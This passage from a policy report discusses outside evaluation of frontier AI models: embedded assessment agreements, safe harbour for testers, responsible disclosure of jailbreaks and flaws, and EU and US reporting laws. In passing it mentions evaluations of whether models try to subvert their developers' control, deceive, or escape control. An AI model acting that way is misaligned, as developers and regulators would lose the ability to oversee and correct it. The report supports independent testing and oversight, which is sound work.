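OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither project tests whether models help with weapons.

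Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. An evaluator confined to an agreed scope may never learn that a more important question lies outside it. A team testing only Anthropic's public product, for instance, would not have discovered that filters were missing on the company's contractor platforms.

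The most valuable term in the OpenAI agreements may be what Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If a developer refuses to give a tester access to a version without safeguards, the tester can then say so, and readers can discount the result. A confidentiality agreement like the one David Relman signed can prevent a tester from disclosing even that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators publicly try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. The proposal concerns models that escape control, but it would suit misuse too. For example, a tester can check the claim that "the biological filters run on every route to the model", but "our safeguards are robust" is too vague to check.

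An evaluator with access and publication rights may still have a conflict of interest if it hopes for repeat business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers separating who pays from who evaluates, through a fund that distributes money to qualified evaluators. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

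### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

Hobbyists, journalists and most academics have no agreement with the developer. Testing whether a model will help with weapons usually breaks its terms of use, so the developer may close the tester's account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models also risk legal threats, and that this led Longpre and colleagues to call for a safe harbour in 2024. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow published rules.

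The main objection is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. A developer can reduce this risk by registering testers in advance, limiting what they may ask for, and requiring them to report what they find. It can also protect testers from lawsuits while still monitoring their accounts. This seems the right balance for biological weapons, because exempting a tester from the filters could be more dangerous than the flaws the tester was looking for.

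People who want more outside testing often point to software security, where researchers commonly report a flaw to the company privately and give it a deadline, often 90 days, before publishing. At a workshop on third-party evaluation described by Princeton CITP, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised the usual practice, where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In 2025, Longpre and many co-authors proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre to pass reports to every affected company. The centre would be especially useful for jailbreaks, since one that works on one company's chatbot may also work on another's. It would need strict security because it would hold a collection of working attacks.

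A tester who finds a flaw should send the developer the conversation and the log of attempts through a secure channel, ask for confirmation and propose a date for publication. If the developer doesn't reply, or the model's answer looks usable as a weapon, the tester should contact a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute or CAISI in the US. The tester can then publish a description of the failure that leaves out the prompts and the dangerous steps.

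### What the law requires in December 2026

Some reporting is now compulsory for the largest developers, but most of the practices above remain voluntary.

| Rule | Status | Main duties that bear on misuse tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. |
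| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | Signatories send the AI Office a detailed model report, use outside evaluators in many cases, and publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce risk. |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. |
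| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. |

The EU rules require more testing than California's SB 53 but less publication. A developer can meet the EU's requirements largely through documents that only officials read. In California the public gets a summary, but the law doesn't set a minimum number of prompts, require confidence intervals or make developers hire an outside tester. A developer could comply with SB 53 and still meet very few of STREAM's criteria.

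SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that exaggerates a null result takes a legal risk. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This is close to labelling each redaction, but no outside party confirms that the missing material is unimportant.

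Incident-reporting laws cover little of what red-teamers find. In California, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is mainly limited to events that cause injury and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test. A universal jailbreak that a tester discovers before anyone misuses it would generally not qualify, so the developer can keep it private.

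These laws also rely heavily on computing power to decide which models they cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A developer that trains a dangerous model more efficiently could stay below California's threshold. The EU's rules are harder to escape because its AI Office can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

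The EU code comes closest to offering evaluators a safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. They also promise not to delay publication, normally, by more than 30 business days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. In the United States, the access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their evaluators is based on contracts and public pledges, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. STREAM, Kaur's template, the Frontier Model Forum's tiers and AEF-1 are voluntary everywhere.
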